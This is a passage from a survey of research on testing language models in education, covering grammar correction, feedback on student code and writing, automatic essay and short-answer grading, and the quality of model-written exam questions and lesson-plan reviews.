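Models' corrections that differ from the reference are often as good or better. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (Labib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,730 such differing edits by its best model. Two judges compared each edit with the reference's version, and people decided where the judges disagreed. The model's edit was better in 35.6% of cases, the two were equally good in 38.2%, and the reference was better in 26.2%. The model therefore deserved no penalty for about three quarters of these edits. However, it had extra training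 on learners' essays, and a model without that training might do worse.

Some unmatched edits are needless, though. In an example from *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026), a learner wrote "when the semester start, students can not get away from the sunshine", then mentioned beach and travelling. The reference correction makes two edits, changing "start" to "starts" and "away from" to "over". Llama-3.1-8B also wrote "starts", but it shortened "can not" to "can't", put "the" before "beach", changed "travelling" to the American spelling and added irrelevant text at the end. Leaving out the added text, one of its four edits matches the reference, which gives an F0.5 of 0.28. If the model had changed only "start", it would have scored 0.83.

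Researchers call this habit *overcorrection*. It does the most damage in text with few errors, where nearly every extra change is a false one. On ordinary web text, only 19.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's edits matched the reference, compared with 52.3% on learners' essays. Goto and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model correct each sentence eight times and keeping only the edits that appeared in enough versions. This raised F0.5 on the web text from 22.9 to 36.9 (out of 100), though recall fell by almost half. Prompting a model to avoid unnecessary changes can fail. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025), three GPT models received overcorrected text with that instruction, and the overall score went down.

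Overcorrection is a fault only if the test is meant to measure minimal correction. Another benchmark, JFLEG, also accepts edits that make a sentence more fluent. On JFLEG, the voting method worked best when it kept edits that appeared in only one to three of the eight versions. A student who wants to know which words were wrong needs minimal edits, while one polishing a job application may prefer a rewrite.

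In 2023, Caines, Benedetto and colleagues, in *On the application of Large Language Models for language teaching*, concluded that large language models on their own did not beat the best grammar correction systems on the standard measures. Labib and colleagues' F0.5 scores show how far this has changed:

| System | BEA-2019 essays | CoNLL-14 essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 0.459 | – |
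| DeepSeek-V3, prompt only | 0.493 | 0.592 |
| GECToR, an older specialised system | 0.563 | 0.631 |
| Llama 3.3, with extra training | 0.642 | 0.629 |
| GPT-4o, with extra training | 0.660 | 0.675 |
| Seven earlier systems, voting | 0.629 | 0.703 |

Language models match or beat the older single systems at correcting grammar, but only after training on corrected essays. A school that prompts a chatbot without that training is likely to get more unnecessary changes. The language models tested date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the strongest models of late 2026 perform.

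The overall score also hides large differences between kinds of error. The trained GPT-4o corrected 96% of spelling mistakes but only 41% of wrongly chosen nouns. Its rate of false edits was 6.7% for spelling and over 50% for added adjectives and adverbs. A learner whose main problem is word choice would get much less reliable help than the overall score suggests.

### Program repair as a stand-in for feedback

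A similar task in programming is *repair*, in which the model fixes a student's faulty program. Unit tests can check the repair automatically by comparing the program's output with the expected output. *Hints-In-Browser* (2024) treats the quality of a model's repairs as a good proxy for the quality of its hints, and the repairs should change the student's code as little as possible.

Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas (2025), in *Direct Repair Optimization*, tested the link by training two small models on repair alone and then measuring their feedback. Each repair earned a reward

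r = f + p

where *f* is 1 if the repaired program passes every test, 0.5 if it passes more tests than the student's version did, −1 if it does not compile, and 0 otherwise. The second part, *p*, measures how much text the repair shares with the student's program, and it counts only if all the tests pass. In their illustration, the student should return the remainder after dividing a by b but writes `a // b`, which gives the whole-number quotient. Replacing `//` with `%` earns the full reward for *f* and nearly the full reward for *p*. Rewriting the whole program could pass the same tests but would earn less.

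The training improved the models' feedback, although they had not been trained to give it. For the Qwen model, the share of accurate explanations rose from 49.6% to 59.8%, and the share of correct hints rose from 85.1% to 90.7%. The Llama model improved less. Two judges had to agree on each verdict, but no person checked their decisions. Koutcheme and colleagues note that repair trains a model to notice mistakes, not to explain them to a learner.

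*Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025) found that the expected link between successful program repair and better feedback did not hold for individual replies. In most cases, ChatGPT's feedback was more likely to mention a real error when its repaired program failed the tests.

The two findings are compatible. Koutcheme and colleagues started from evidence that models better at repair also tend to write better feedback, whereas the ChatGPT study compared replies from one system. A repair score may therefore help a school choose between models, but it cannot show whether a particular comment is right.

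Unit tests also cannot show how a student uses feedback. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations rarely followed students over several attempts in real courses.

### Comments on 20,000 English drafts

Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, studied written feedback on 20,255 drafts by 1,899 students in a compulsory university course for learners of English. GPT-4o corrected each draft, and one of three systems then turned the corrections into comments on what was wrong and what to do. Two of the systems used GPT-4o to write the comments, and the third filled in fixed templates. Students had to make the changes themselves.

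Four experienced teachers rated 581 of the comments. On the more representative half of the sample, the two GPT-4o systems averaged 4.5 and 4.4 out of 5 for overall quality, and the template system averaged 3.1. Students could also press a like or dislike button, and 92% of their ratings were likes.

Teachers' and students' judgments of the same comments were largely unrelated. Teachers gave an average rating of 4.12 to comments that students liked and 3.83 to comments that students disliked, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). None of the teachers' yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the comment was factually correct, was significantly related to likes or dislikes either. Coyne and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different things.

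That conclusion may be too strong. Students gave only 45 dislikes, which leaves little chance of detecting a relationship, and the difference in ratings was in the expected direction. The teachers also agreed only moderately about overall quality (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.45), and noisy ratings make a relationship harder to detect.

The template system provides better evidence of a real difference. Teachers judged that only 28% to 41% of its comments explained what was wrong and why, compared with at least 98% of the GPT-4o comments. Students still liked 90% of the template comments they rated, close to the 93% and 95% for the other two systems. Perhaps many students wanted only the correction, which most template comments and nearly all GPT-4o comments stated outright.

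Neither set of verdicts measures learning. The study had no comparison group and no matched tests before and after the course, so Coyne and colleagues report no estimate of learning gains. Half of the students never opened the feedback.

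## Testing automatic grading

Grades are easier to check than comments, because benchmark builders can compare a model's grade directly with a person's, while a helpful comment may differ from what a teacher would have written. A grading benchmark consists of student answers, marks from human graders and a measure of agreement. The tested model reads the question, the rubric and one answer, and returns a mark. In the better benchmarks, two people mark each answer independently, so readers can see how closely trained graders agree. Models that score other models' output do a similar job, so most of the checks below apply to them too.

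### Quadratic weighted kappa

Most researchers report *quadratic weighted kappa*, written κ. It equals 1 if two graders give identical marks and 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. Large disagreements lower it much more than small ones:

κ = 1 − Σ w(i, j) O(i, j) / Σ w(i, j) E(i, j), with w(i, j) = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

O(i, j) is the number of essays that got mark *i* from the teacher and mark *j* from the machine. E(i, j) is the number expected by chance, which is the teacher's count of *i* times the machine's count of *j*, divided by the number of essays. K is the number of marks on the scale. On a scale from 1 to 4, a disagreement of one mark has a weight of 1/9, two marks 4/9 and three marks 1.

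Suppose a teacher and three machine graders mark the same ten essays from 1 to 4, and the teacher finds none worth a 4.

| Essay | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Generous grader | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Erratic grader | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Flat grader | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

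The generous grader gives every essay one mark too many, so the upper sum is 10 × 1/9 = 10/9. For the lower sum, the teacher's 1 and the generous grader's 4 would fall on the same essay by chance 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 times, and this pair has a weight of 1. Adding the weighted counts for every other pair of marks gives 22/9, so κ = 1 − 10/22 ≈ 0.55.

The erratic grader is right on six essays, off by one mark on two others and off by two marks on the remaining two. Its upper sum is also 10/9, but its lower sum is only 14/9, so κ = 1 − 10/14 = 0.29.

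| Grader | Kappa | Exact agreement | Mean error | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.55 | 0% | 1.0 | +1 |
| Erratic | 0.29 | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | 40% | 0.6 | 0 |

The erratic grader scores better than the generous one on exact agreement and mean error, but worse on kappa. Kappa is the better guide here because a school could correct the generous grader by subtracting a mark, but would have to reread the essays to correct the erratic one. The flat grader has the same mean error as the erratic one, although its marks contain no information. A benchmark should also report the average bias, because kappa alone doesn't show that the generous grader's fault is so easy to fix.

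### Essay and short-answer datasets

The best-known essay collection comes from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a 2012 Hewlett Foundation competition. It lacks information about the writers, and its rubrics vary from one set of essays to another. *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASAP 2.0 to fix these faults. ASAP 2.0 extends an earlier collection, PERSUADE, and *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation* describes PERSUADE's current version. *Measuring second language proficiency* (Crossley, Tian and colleagues) presents ELLIPSE, a collection written entirely by learners of English.

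| Dataset | Answers | Human marks |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP | Eight sets of essays and longer responses by American school students | Two raters, rubric varies by set |
| ASAP 2.0 | About 25,000 argumentative essays based on source texts | One rubric, 1 to 6 |
| PERSUADE 2.0 | Over 25,000 argumentative essays, grades 6 to 12, 15 topics | Writing quality and effectiveness of the parts |
| ELLIPSE | About 6,500 essays by learners of English | Language proficiency |
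| TOEFL11 | 12,100 English test essays by speakers of 11 languages | Low, medium or high |
| ASAP short answers | Ten questions on science and reading | Human raters, agreement known for each question |
| SciEntsBank | Short science answers | Five labels, from correct to off the subject |
| GCSE mock exams | 32,534 answers in five subjects, 15% with handwriting | Two examiners |

### Current models beside human graders

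In 2023, Caines and colleagues cited a kappa of 0.388 for an early GPT model on TOEFL11, which rose to 0.605 when researchers added measures of vocabulary and grammar. Li, Chen and colleagues reviewed 65 studies published up to August 2025, most of which used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many results fell below 0.70, the minimum that testing organisations usually want before they let a machine score essays. Li and colleagues did not calculate an average, partly because some studies reported only their best result and others reported a range.

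*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the same 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0 with the same rubric and prompt. The best model, GLM-5.2, reached an agreement of 0.604 with human scores, and the median was 0.481. Agreement between human raters was 0.745. Four Claude models marked only the first 50 essays. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748, about the same as the agreement between human raters, but with so few essays the 95% interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85.

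In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) report better results on answers to mock versions of GCSEs, the national exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. They compared each model's average agreement with the two examiners against the examiners' agreement with each other.

| Test | Best model | Machine and human | Human and human |
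|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0, 1,000 essays | GLM-5.2 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| ASAP 2.0, 50 essays | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GCSE English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GCSE mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GCSE science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model can agree with examiners more closely than they agree with each other if its marks contain less random error than theirs. If each examiner's mark is the mark the essay deserves plus a random error, and the two examiners agree at 0.65, a marker with no random error would agree with each of them at about 0.8, roughly the square root of 0.65. GPT-5.5's 0.75 is consistent with a steady marker that lands near the middle of the two examiners. But agreement could be just as high if the model and both examiners overvalued the same thing, such as ambitious vocabulary.

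Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, whose mock exams supplied the answers. Their English result rests on only eight questions, and they picked the best model for each subject after seeing the scores, although the models differed little. Strong results in GCSE mathematics may not carry over to longer proofs and derivations. On the real exam answers in RealMath-Eval, Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's mark far less often than a second human marker did.

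### What human marks reward

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 published results on the ten ASAP short-answer questions. Models did worse on reading questions than on science questions, and how closely human markers agreed on a question did not predict how well models marked it. The second finding rests on only ten questions, and its interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. Most papers that use the dataset either don't report kappa or don't cover all ten questions, so Hardy suspects that researchers leave out the questions on which models do badly.

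Human marks may also reward something other than good writing. In ASAP 2.0, longer essays got higher marks from people, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between length and mark. For the median model it was 0.42. Rangel and Davalos tested how far length alone could go. They learned from 100 human-marked essays which lengths matched which marks, then applied this to the rest and reached a kappa of 0.688. No open-weight model did as well. A formula that combined length with the average mark *m* of the three best models reached 0.758, which is about the level of human agreement. In one of their runs it was

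s = −6.91 + 0.57 *m* + 1.39 ln(words)

and a further step converted *s* into a mark. A 610-word essay that all three models marked 3 came out as a 4, and the human mark was 5. By the same formula, an essay of a little over 800 words would get a 5 even if the three models thought it no better.

Longer essays may deserve some extra credit, since developing an argument takes words, but tired raters may also reward length out of habit. If habit is part of the reason, kappa falls when a model correctly gives a long, rambling essay a low mark, and rises when the length formula repeats the raters' mistake. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length for decisions that matter, but recommend it as a check. A benchmark that reports what length alone can achieve lets readers see how much a model adds.

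Human marks can also be doubtful. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned on 480 marked essays to mark all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11. Only two essays got a mark two bands away from the official one, and in both cases the official mark was low and the model's was high. Gayed read both and found competent essays that broke off in mid-sentence, so the raters may have seen a different text or penalised an unfinished one.

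### Marks that bunch in the middle

Models tend to avoid the ends of the scale. On ASAP 2.0, 97% of the open-weight models' marks were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of people's marks. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people marked 6, and 2.15 to essays that people marked 1. The strongest and weakest writers therefore got the least accurate marks. These errors barely affect agreement within one mark, which ranged from 82% to 95%, because most essays deserve a middle mark.

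Calibration helps with grading essays. Rangel and Davalos's calibration formula gave a 5 or 6 to 71% of the essays that people had marked 5 or 6, compared with 9% for the best model without it.

Automatic grading of short answers can be least reliable for answers in the middle of the scale. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 152 Israeli high-school students, who explained how smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. A biology education expert marked each answer on ten yes-or-no criteria. A second expert then marked the answers on the same criteria, as did GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and a smaller model trained on marked answers from 669 students.

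The second expert's grades stayed close to the first's at every level of answer quality. The language models graded fully right and fully wrong answers well, but did much worse on partly right ones. When an answer met four to six of the ten criteria, GPT-4o with two marked examples per criterion disagreed with the first expert on an average of three or more. More examples narrowed the gap, and the smaller trained model was the best automatic grader overall. The comparison slightly favors the second expert, who had worked with the first on the same rubric before. The models' weakness on partly right answers still matters for teaching, because students with partial understanding have the most to gain from an accurate diagnosis.

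### Errors that fall on some groups

Average agreement can hide unfair errors, so researchers compare students from different groups who got the same human mark. Gayed's corpus allows this comparison because it has 1,100 essays by speakers of each of 11 first languages. Within every band of official marks, the model gave higher marks to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gaps were 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30 points in the low, medium and high bands, on a scale from 0 to 5. The model moved 51% of the European group's low-band essays up to medium, but only 34% of the East Asian group's.

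The amount of training data from each language did not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost equal numbers of the training essays (56 and 52), yet the model gave Korean speakers low scores for their band and Spanish speakers high ones.

This may be bias, but the official bands are too coarse to prove it. In the official marks, 61% of German speakers' essays were in the high band, compared with 17% of Japanese speakers'. The German speakers' essays in that band were therefore probably nearer the top of it than the Japanese speakers', so even a perfect grader would have given them higher marks on average. Comparing the model's marks with the raters' original half-point marks would answer much of the question, but the public corpus does not include them.

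*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) found that scoring models gave high-performing English learners lower marks than they deserved on California's science test, and traced this to the small number of such students in the training data. Adding artificial examples reduced the gap about as much as adding real ones. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) found no gender bias on a French certification test, and only small biases by language and task among essays on which the human raters disagreed.

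Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade story twice, once with the student labelled "White" and once "Black". The story scored 1 out of 2 with the first label and 0 with the second. One pair of replies cannot show that the label caused the difference, because ChatGPT can also give different scores to identical requests. Repeating each version many times would show whether the label affects the score. Grading can also be biased without labels. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves them out and tests whether writing style alone affects the score.

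### Marking the same essay twice

A model's marks are often fairly stable when it repeats the task. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each mark 996 SciEntsBank answers three times, on five criteria from 0 to 4. The reliability of the averaged scores was at least 0.977 for every model, where 1 is perfect. Two runs of GPT gave an answer exactly the same average score only 36% of the time. Reliability was still high because the differences between runs were small (0.24 points on average) compared with the differences between good and bad answers.

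Stable marks can still be too harsh. Zhao and Li took an average score of at least 3 to mean that a model had marked an answer as correct. Qianwen marked only half of the correct answers as correct, and DeepSeek marked 71%, although the two models' scores correlated at 0.90.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured this harshness on a larger scale, with hypotheses and analysis rules fixed before any data were collected. Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, three times each. Every model's marks had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with human marks, but the models' average marks for the same Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Two such models would rank almost equally by correlation, yet a student could pass with one and fail with the other.

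One or two runs were enough for a stable mark, but even the average of repeated marks was further from the human mark than a second trained rater's was on three of the four ASAP sets. The average mark also changed in all five comparisons between an older and a newer model, by as much as 133 points. A school that updated its grader between autumn and spring could therefore see a whole year group appear to decline.

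### Marking a question the model has not seen

A grader that works on one question may fail on another. For the ASAP 2.0 essays, the median model's kappa ranged from 0.38 on a question about driverless cars to 0.58 on one about car-free cities. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. Agreement also depends on the kind of thinking a question requires. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), it was highest on questions at the lowest of four cognitive levels. Adding a structured rubric reduced every model's errors and cut GPT's mean error by more than a quarter.

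To test transfer, researchers train or calibrate a grader on some questions and test it on others. Gayed's model learned from essays on two topics, and its kappa on eight new ones stayed between 0.68 and 0.73. It was no more accurate on topics close to the training topics than on the rest. Rangel and Davalos fitted their formula on six topics and tested it on a seventh, repeating this until each of the seven had been the test topic. The average kappa was 0.74, and it was at least 0.70 on five topics. On car-free cities, which had the longest essays, length and marks were related differently than on the other topics, and the formula did worse than the best model alone.

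### Evidence for feedback and for marks that count

Using a model for feedback during practice requires evidence that it can identify what an answer is missing. Overall kappa is weak evidence of this, and a teacher would learn more from agreement on each criterion, reported separately for weak, partly right and strong answers. In Zhao and Li's study, the models gave correct answers an average of 3.1 out of 4 and incomplete answers 2.5, a fairly narrow gap for a student who wants to know whether an answer is complete. Harsh grading matters less if students see only comments, and a wrong comment does limited harm if they can ask the teacher about it. Caines and colleagues recommended starting with such uses and keeping a person involved.

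A mark that counts towards a grade or a place on a course needs more evidence. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) point out that a case for validity has to cover the whole assessment system, including the writing tasks, the rubrics and the training of raters. A published kappa from other students and questions is not enough to validate the grader, so the school needs its own sample of answers from the students and questions it will grade, with two human marks per answer. Fifty essays are too few, because the 95% interval in Rangel and Davalos's comparison was typically about 0.18 either side of the score. A school could not tell a kappa of 0.55 from one of 0.70.

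Smaller samples can be enough to correct a model's scale. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays removed most of the error that calibration can remove. In the worst case, calibration cut the share of students a model wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, which is still too high to let a model alone determine who passes. People should check marks near a pass line and very high or very low marks, where the essay models were weakest. The school should compare groups of students with the same human mark, on the finest scale available.

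These checks apply to one version of one model. To detect later changes, a school can keep a fixed set of essays and have the grader mark them again after every update. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts that Sunkavalli measured, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

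## Testing generated questions and teaching materials

Researchers can check a model's marking against a teacher's, but they can't do the same for the quiz questions or lesson plans it writes, because good teachers would each write different ones. They can test questions on students, whose answers show whether a question works. For lesson plans and reading texts, they mostly have experts or judges read the material and score it.

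### Rating a question by reading it

*Dr.Academy* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had 11 models read passages and write questions at each level of Bloom's taxonomy. GPT-4 then scored each question three times, giving it 0 or 1 on each of four criteria, and the majority score counted.

- Relevance: the question is more than 50% relevant to the passage.
- Coverage: all the questions on a passage together cover more than half of it.
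- Representativeness: the question captures more than half of the passage's important content.
- Consistency: the question matches a level of the taxonomy.

GPT-4 came first overall. The questions it generated from Wikipedia passages scored 100% for relevance, 98.5% for consistency, 80.1% for representativeness and 54.5% for coverage.

These criteria are a rough guide to quality. A question about one crucial step in a passage would probably fail on representativeness, though teachers often ask such questions. Chen and colleagues describe the consistency criterion as a match with the intended level, but their scoring rule gives the point to a question that fits any of the six levels. Read literally, the rule would pass a recall question that a model had labelled as analysis.

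Three education graduates scored a sample of the questions, and across the 11 models their scores correlated with GPT-4's at 0.947. A high correlation is easy to get when models range from very weak to strong, as these did, and some large disagreements remained. For example, GPT-4 gave the largest LLaMA2 model 78.7 overall and the smallest 56.7, while the graduates rated the two about equally (68.4 and 68.7, averaged over the four criteria). Chen and colleagues also replaced any statement on which the graduates' ratings differed too much, so the human scores understate how much the graduates disagreed. The study did not have students answer the questions.

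### Difficulty and discrimination

Testing organisations often place new questions in a real exam without counting them towards the result, as *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes. They then analyse the answers, looking mainly at two properties.

*Difficulty* is the share of students who answer correctly, written *p*. A high *p* means an easy question, so some researchers report 1 − *p* instead. *Discrimination* is how well the question separates students who know the material from those who don't. A simple measure of it, *D*, is the question's success rate among the students with the highest scores on the whole test minus its success rate among those with the lowest.

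Suppose 60 students take a quiz that includes the question "What is 1/2 + 1/3?", with four options. The teacher sorts the students into three groups of 20 by total score.

| Answer | Top 20 | Middle 20 | Bottom 20 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 (correct) | 18 | 12 | 6 | 36 |
| 2/5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2/6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here *p* = 36/60 = 0.6, and *D* = 18/20 − 6/20 = 0.6. The question is moderately easy and separates the groups well.

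Item response theory, which K-12EduBench uses to score models, puts a question's difficulty and discrimination on a scale that does not depend on who took the test. Without the guessing term, a student's chance of a correct answer is P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where the ability θ is 0 for an average student and 1 for a student one standard deviation above average. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a student has an even chance of answering correctly, and *a* is the discrimination. An answer adds *information* about the student's ability equal to a² × P × (1 − P), so a question that nearly everyone gets right adds almost none, even if it is well worded.

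### Well-worded questions that fail

Suppose the writer of the fraction question replaces the option 12 with 10/12, which equals 5/6. The question still reads well. But eight of the top 20 students now pick 10/12, along with three in the middle group and one at the bottom, and all of them are marked wrong. *p* falls to 24/60 = 0.4 and *D* to 10/20 − 5/20 = 0.25, so the question appears harder and much less useful, although the mathematics is the same. Models introduced the same fault into MMLU-Pro when they added options that were meant to be wrong but were correct.

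The original question had a milder fault. Nobody chose 12, so students were in effect choosing among three options, and a guesser's chance was one in three instead of one in four. If 1/6 replaced 12, some students would probably choose it, because they would get 1/6 by multiplying the fractions. A wrong answer key is the easiest fault to detect. If the key gave 2/5, *D* would be 1/20 − 10/20 = −0.45, and a negative value nearly always means that something is wrong.

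Student answers are much less useful for detecting a recall question mislabelled as analysis. A worksheet might explain that 2/5 comes from adding the tops and the bottoms, then tell students to "analyse the mistake" in 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. Students can copy the explanation, and careful readers will do better than careless ones, so both *p* and *D* may look fine. A reviewer can search the lesson for the answer, or replace the mistake with one the lesson never explained, such as 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/6. If most students then fail, the original question tested memory.

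### Field tests of model-written questions

*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review of 60 papers on model-written questions. Most of those papers did not analyse how the questions performed as test items. The 2025 study is one of the largest to do so, with 1,686 students in 91 American college classes.

OpenAI's o3-mini wrote multiple-choice questions from each course's syllabus, homework and old exams. The same model, with a separate prompt, judged each question good or bad, and this repeated until 20 questions had passed. One rejected question asked which mistake would get a biochemistry report returned ungraded, which tests course rules rather than biochemistry. After a final check of the answers, the ten questions that the model rated hardest became the exam.

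In 71 classes, 1,208 students took these exams. In 20 statistics classes, 478 students answered questions from a practice paper for AP Statistics, a standardised exam for American high-school students. The model's questions were somewhat easier than the experts' and discriminated somewhat better. Their average *b* was −0.45 and their average *a* was 1.3. By the formula above, an average student would get a question with these values right about 64% of the time.

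The comparison has several weaknesses. Isley and colleagues did not assign the exams at random. The generated exams covered many subjects, such as chemistry and computer science, while the expert questions covered only statistics. To put everyone on one scale, the analysis gives each student a single ability for both a general reasoning test in January and a subject exam at the end of term, which assumes that students learned nothing in between. Five of the AP questions also served as examples in o3-mini's prompt. The study is still good evidence that a model with course materials and a strict filter can write usable college questions, but it is much weaker evidence about the first ten questions a teacher gets from a chatbot.

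*From Model to Classroom* (2025) tested human-written and model-written Portuguese reading questions on students. On average, students got the human-written questions wrong 23.2% of the time and the easiest set of model-written ones 19.9% of the time. The human-written questions also had the highest discrimination (0.414), and that model-written set had the lowest (0.336). Neither difference was statistically significant, but a study needs many questions to detect gaps of this size, so this is only weak evidence that the sets are equally good.

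Questions that get high ratings can still produce poor test data. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025), students took a test of 17 questions written by GPT-4o for a course on language processing. Experts rated the questions 4.5 out of 5 and students 3.8, but the average *b* was −4.31 and the average *a* was 0.75. An average student would get a question with those values right 96% of the time, and a student two standard deviations below average would get it right 85% of the time. The study calls these values acceptable and comparable to those of human-written tests, but it didn't include a human-written test for comparison. For an average student, one answer adds about 0.02 units of information, against 0.39 for a typical question from Isley and colleagues. The two scales are based on different students, so the comparison is rough, but a teacher would learn very little from this test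 about who had understood the course.

### Predicting difficulty without students

If models could predict difficulty, teachers could skip the trial. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, gave models 1,443 reading and writing questions from a college admission test and had them label each as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4.1 did best, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.578, but it reached 0.447 at its default setting. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on about 1,000 of the labelled questions, scored higher (0.625).

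All the models had trouble with the hard questions, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models find most questions easy and label them accordingly. They also plotted the questions by the meaning of their text and found the three difficulty levels mixed together, so the wording alone may not be enough to predict difficulty.

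Models estimate a question's difficulty better when they play the students. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models answer school maths questions as a class of simulated students, then estimated each question's difficulty from the answers. The estimates correlated with real results from NAEP, the American national assessment, at up to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. Gemma, the weakest of the models at mathematics, predicted best. This fits the earlier finding that models struggle to follow a student's wrong rule, since a model that rarely makes the mistakes is probably worse at predicting which students will.

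*Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) also simulates students of varying ability, but concludes that models are not yet reliable enough to predict question difficulty for high-stakes tests. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) reports that models are similarly weak at measuring discrimination in reading tests, meaning how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones.

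A small trial is often enough to find a broken question. With 60 students, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way for a *p* of 0.6, and about 0.24 either way for a *D* of 0.6. A teacher could therefore spot a negative *D* or an option that nobody picks, but could not tell which of two decent questions is better.

### Rubrics for lesson plans

Lesson plans have no equivalent of *p* and *D*, so researchers use the rubrics that curriculum reviewers use. One is EQuIP, which the American organisation Achieve wrote to check science materials against the Next Generation Science Standards, which most states have adopted or adapted. Its criteria include whether students work to explain a real phenomenon, whether the science is accurate, and whether the materials let the teacher see what students have understood.

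*SciEval* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) scored 273 lessons from published science units from 0 to 3 on 13 EQuIP criteria. Reviewers had already scored the whole units, and two trained coders traced those scores to evidence in each lesson. On the first 29 lessons, the coders' kappa was only 0.23. After two meetings to agree on rules, they reached 0.72 on the same lessons, then 0.86 on 24 others. The 0.86 is the most convincing figure because the coders had not already discussed those lessons. It shows that trained people can trace evidence consistently, which is easier than judging a lesson from scratch.

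The models fell far short of this. Qwen3-4B had the highest quadratic weighted kappa, 0.16, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.04. Extra training on the benchmark's own lessons raised Qwen3-4B's kappa to 0.26. Another version of Qwen had the highest accuracy, 54%, but a kappa of zero, because it gave almost everything the most common score. All six models were small or old, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

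*Judging the Judges* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used larger models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro applied nine EQuIP criteria to 12 science units, and two experts marked whether they agreed with each score and each explanation.

| Model | Average score given (0 to 3) | Experts agreed with the score | Experts agreed with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% |
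| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% |

Gemini looks like the best reviewer, but He and colleagues chose the 12 units because they were excellent, so a program that gave every unit full marks would also have done well. The experts also saw each score before giving their own judgement, which may have raised agreement. SciEval has a similar imbalance, since only 6.5% of its scores from 1 to 3 are a 1. Neither study can show whether a model would recognise a bad lesson, which schools need it to do. Benchmark builders could test this by deliberately damaging good lessons, for example by removing the experiment or adding a scientific error.

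### Rubrics that a model writes

Writing a rubric for every subject, age and task takes experts a lot of time, so *ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to do most of the work. Liu and colleagues interviewed at least 70 education experts and settled on four qualities with fixed weights: teaching method (0.4), personalisation (0.3), creativity (0.2) and values (0.1). For each of 330 scenarios, a model turns these into detailed criteria with good and bad examples, and a judge applies them to sample answers. The model then rewrites any criterion that seems too strict, too lenient or unable to separate the answers. The system scores a fixed set of answers again with each new version of the criteria to check whether the standards have shifted.

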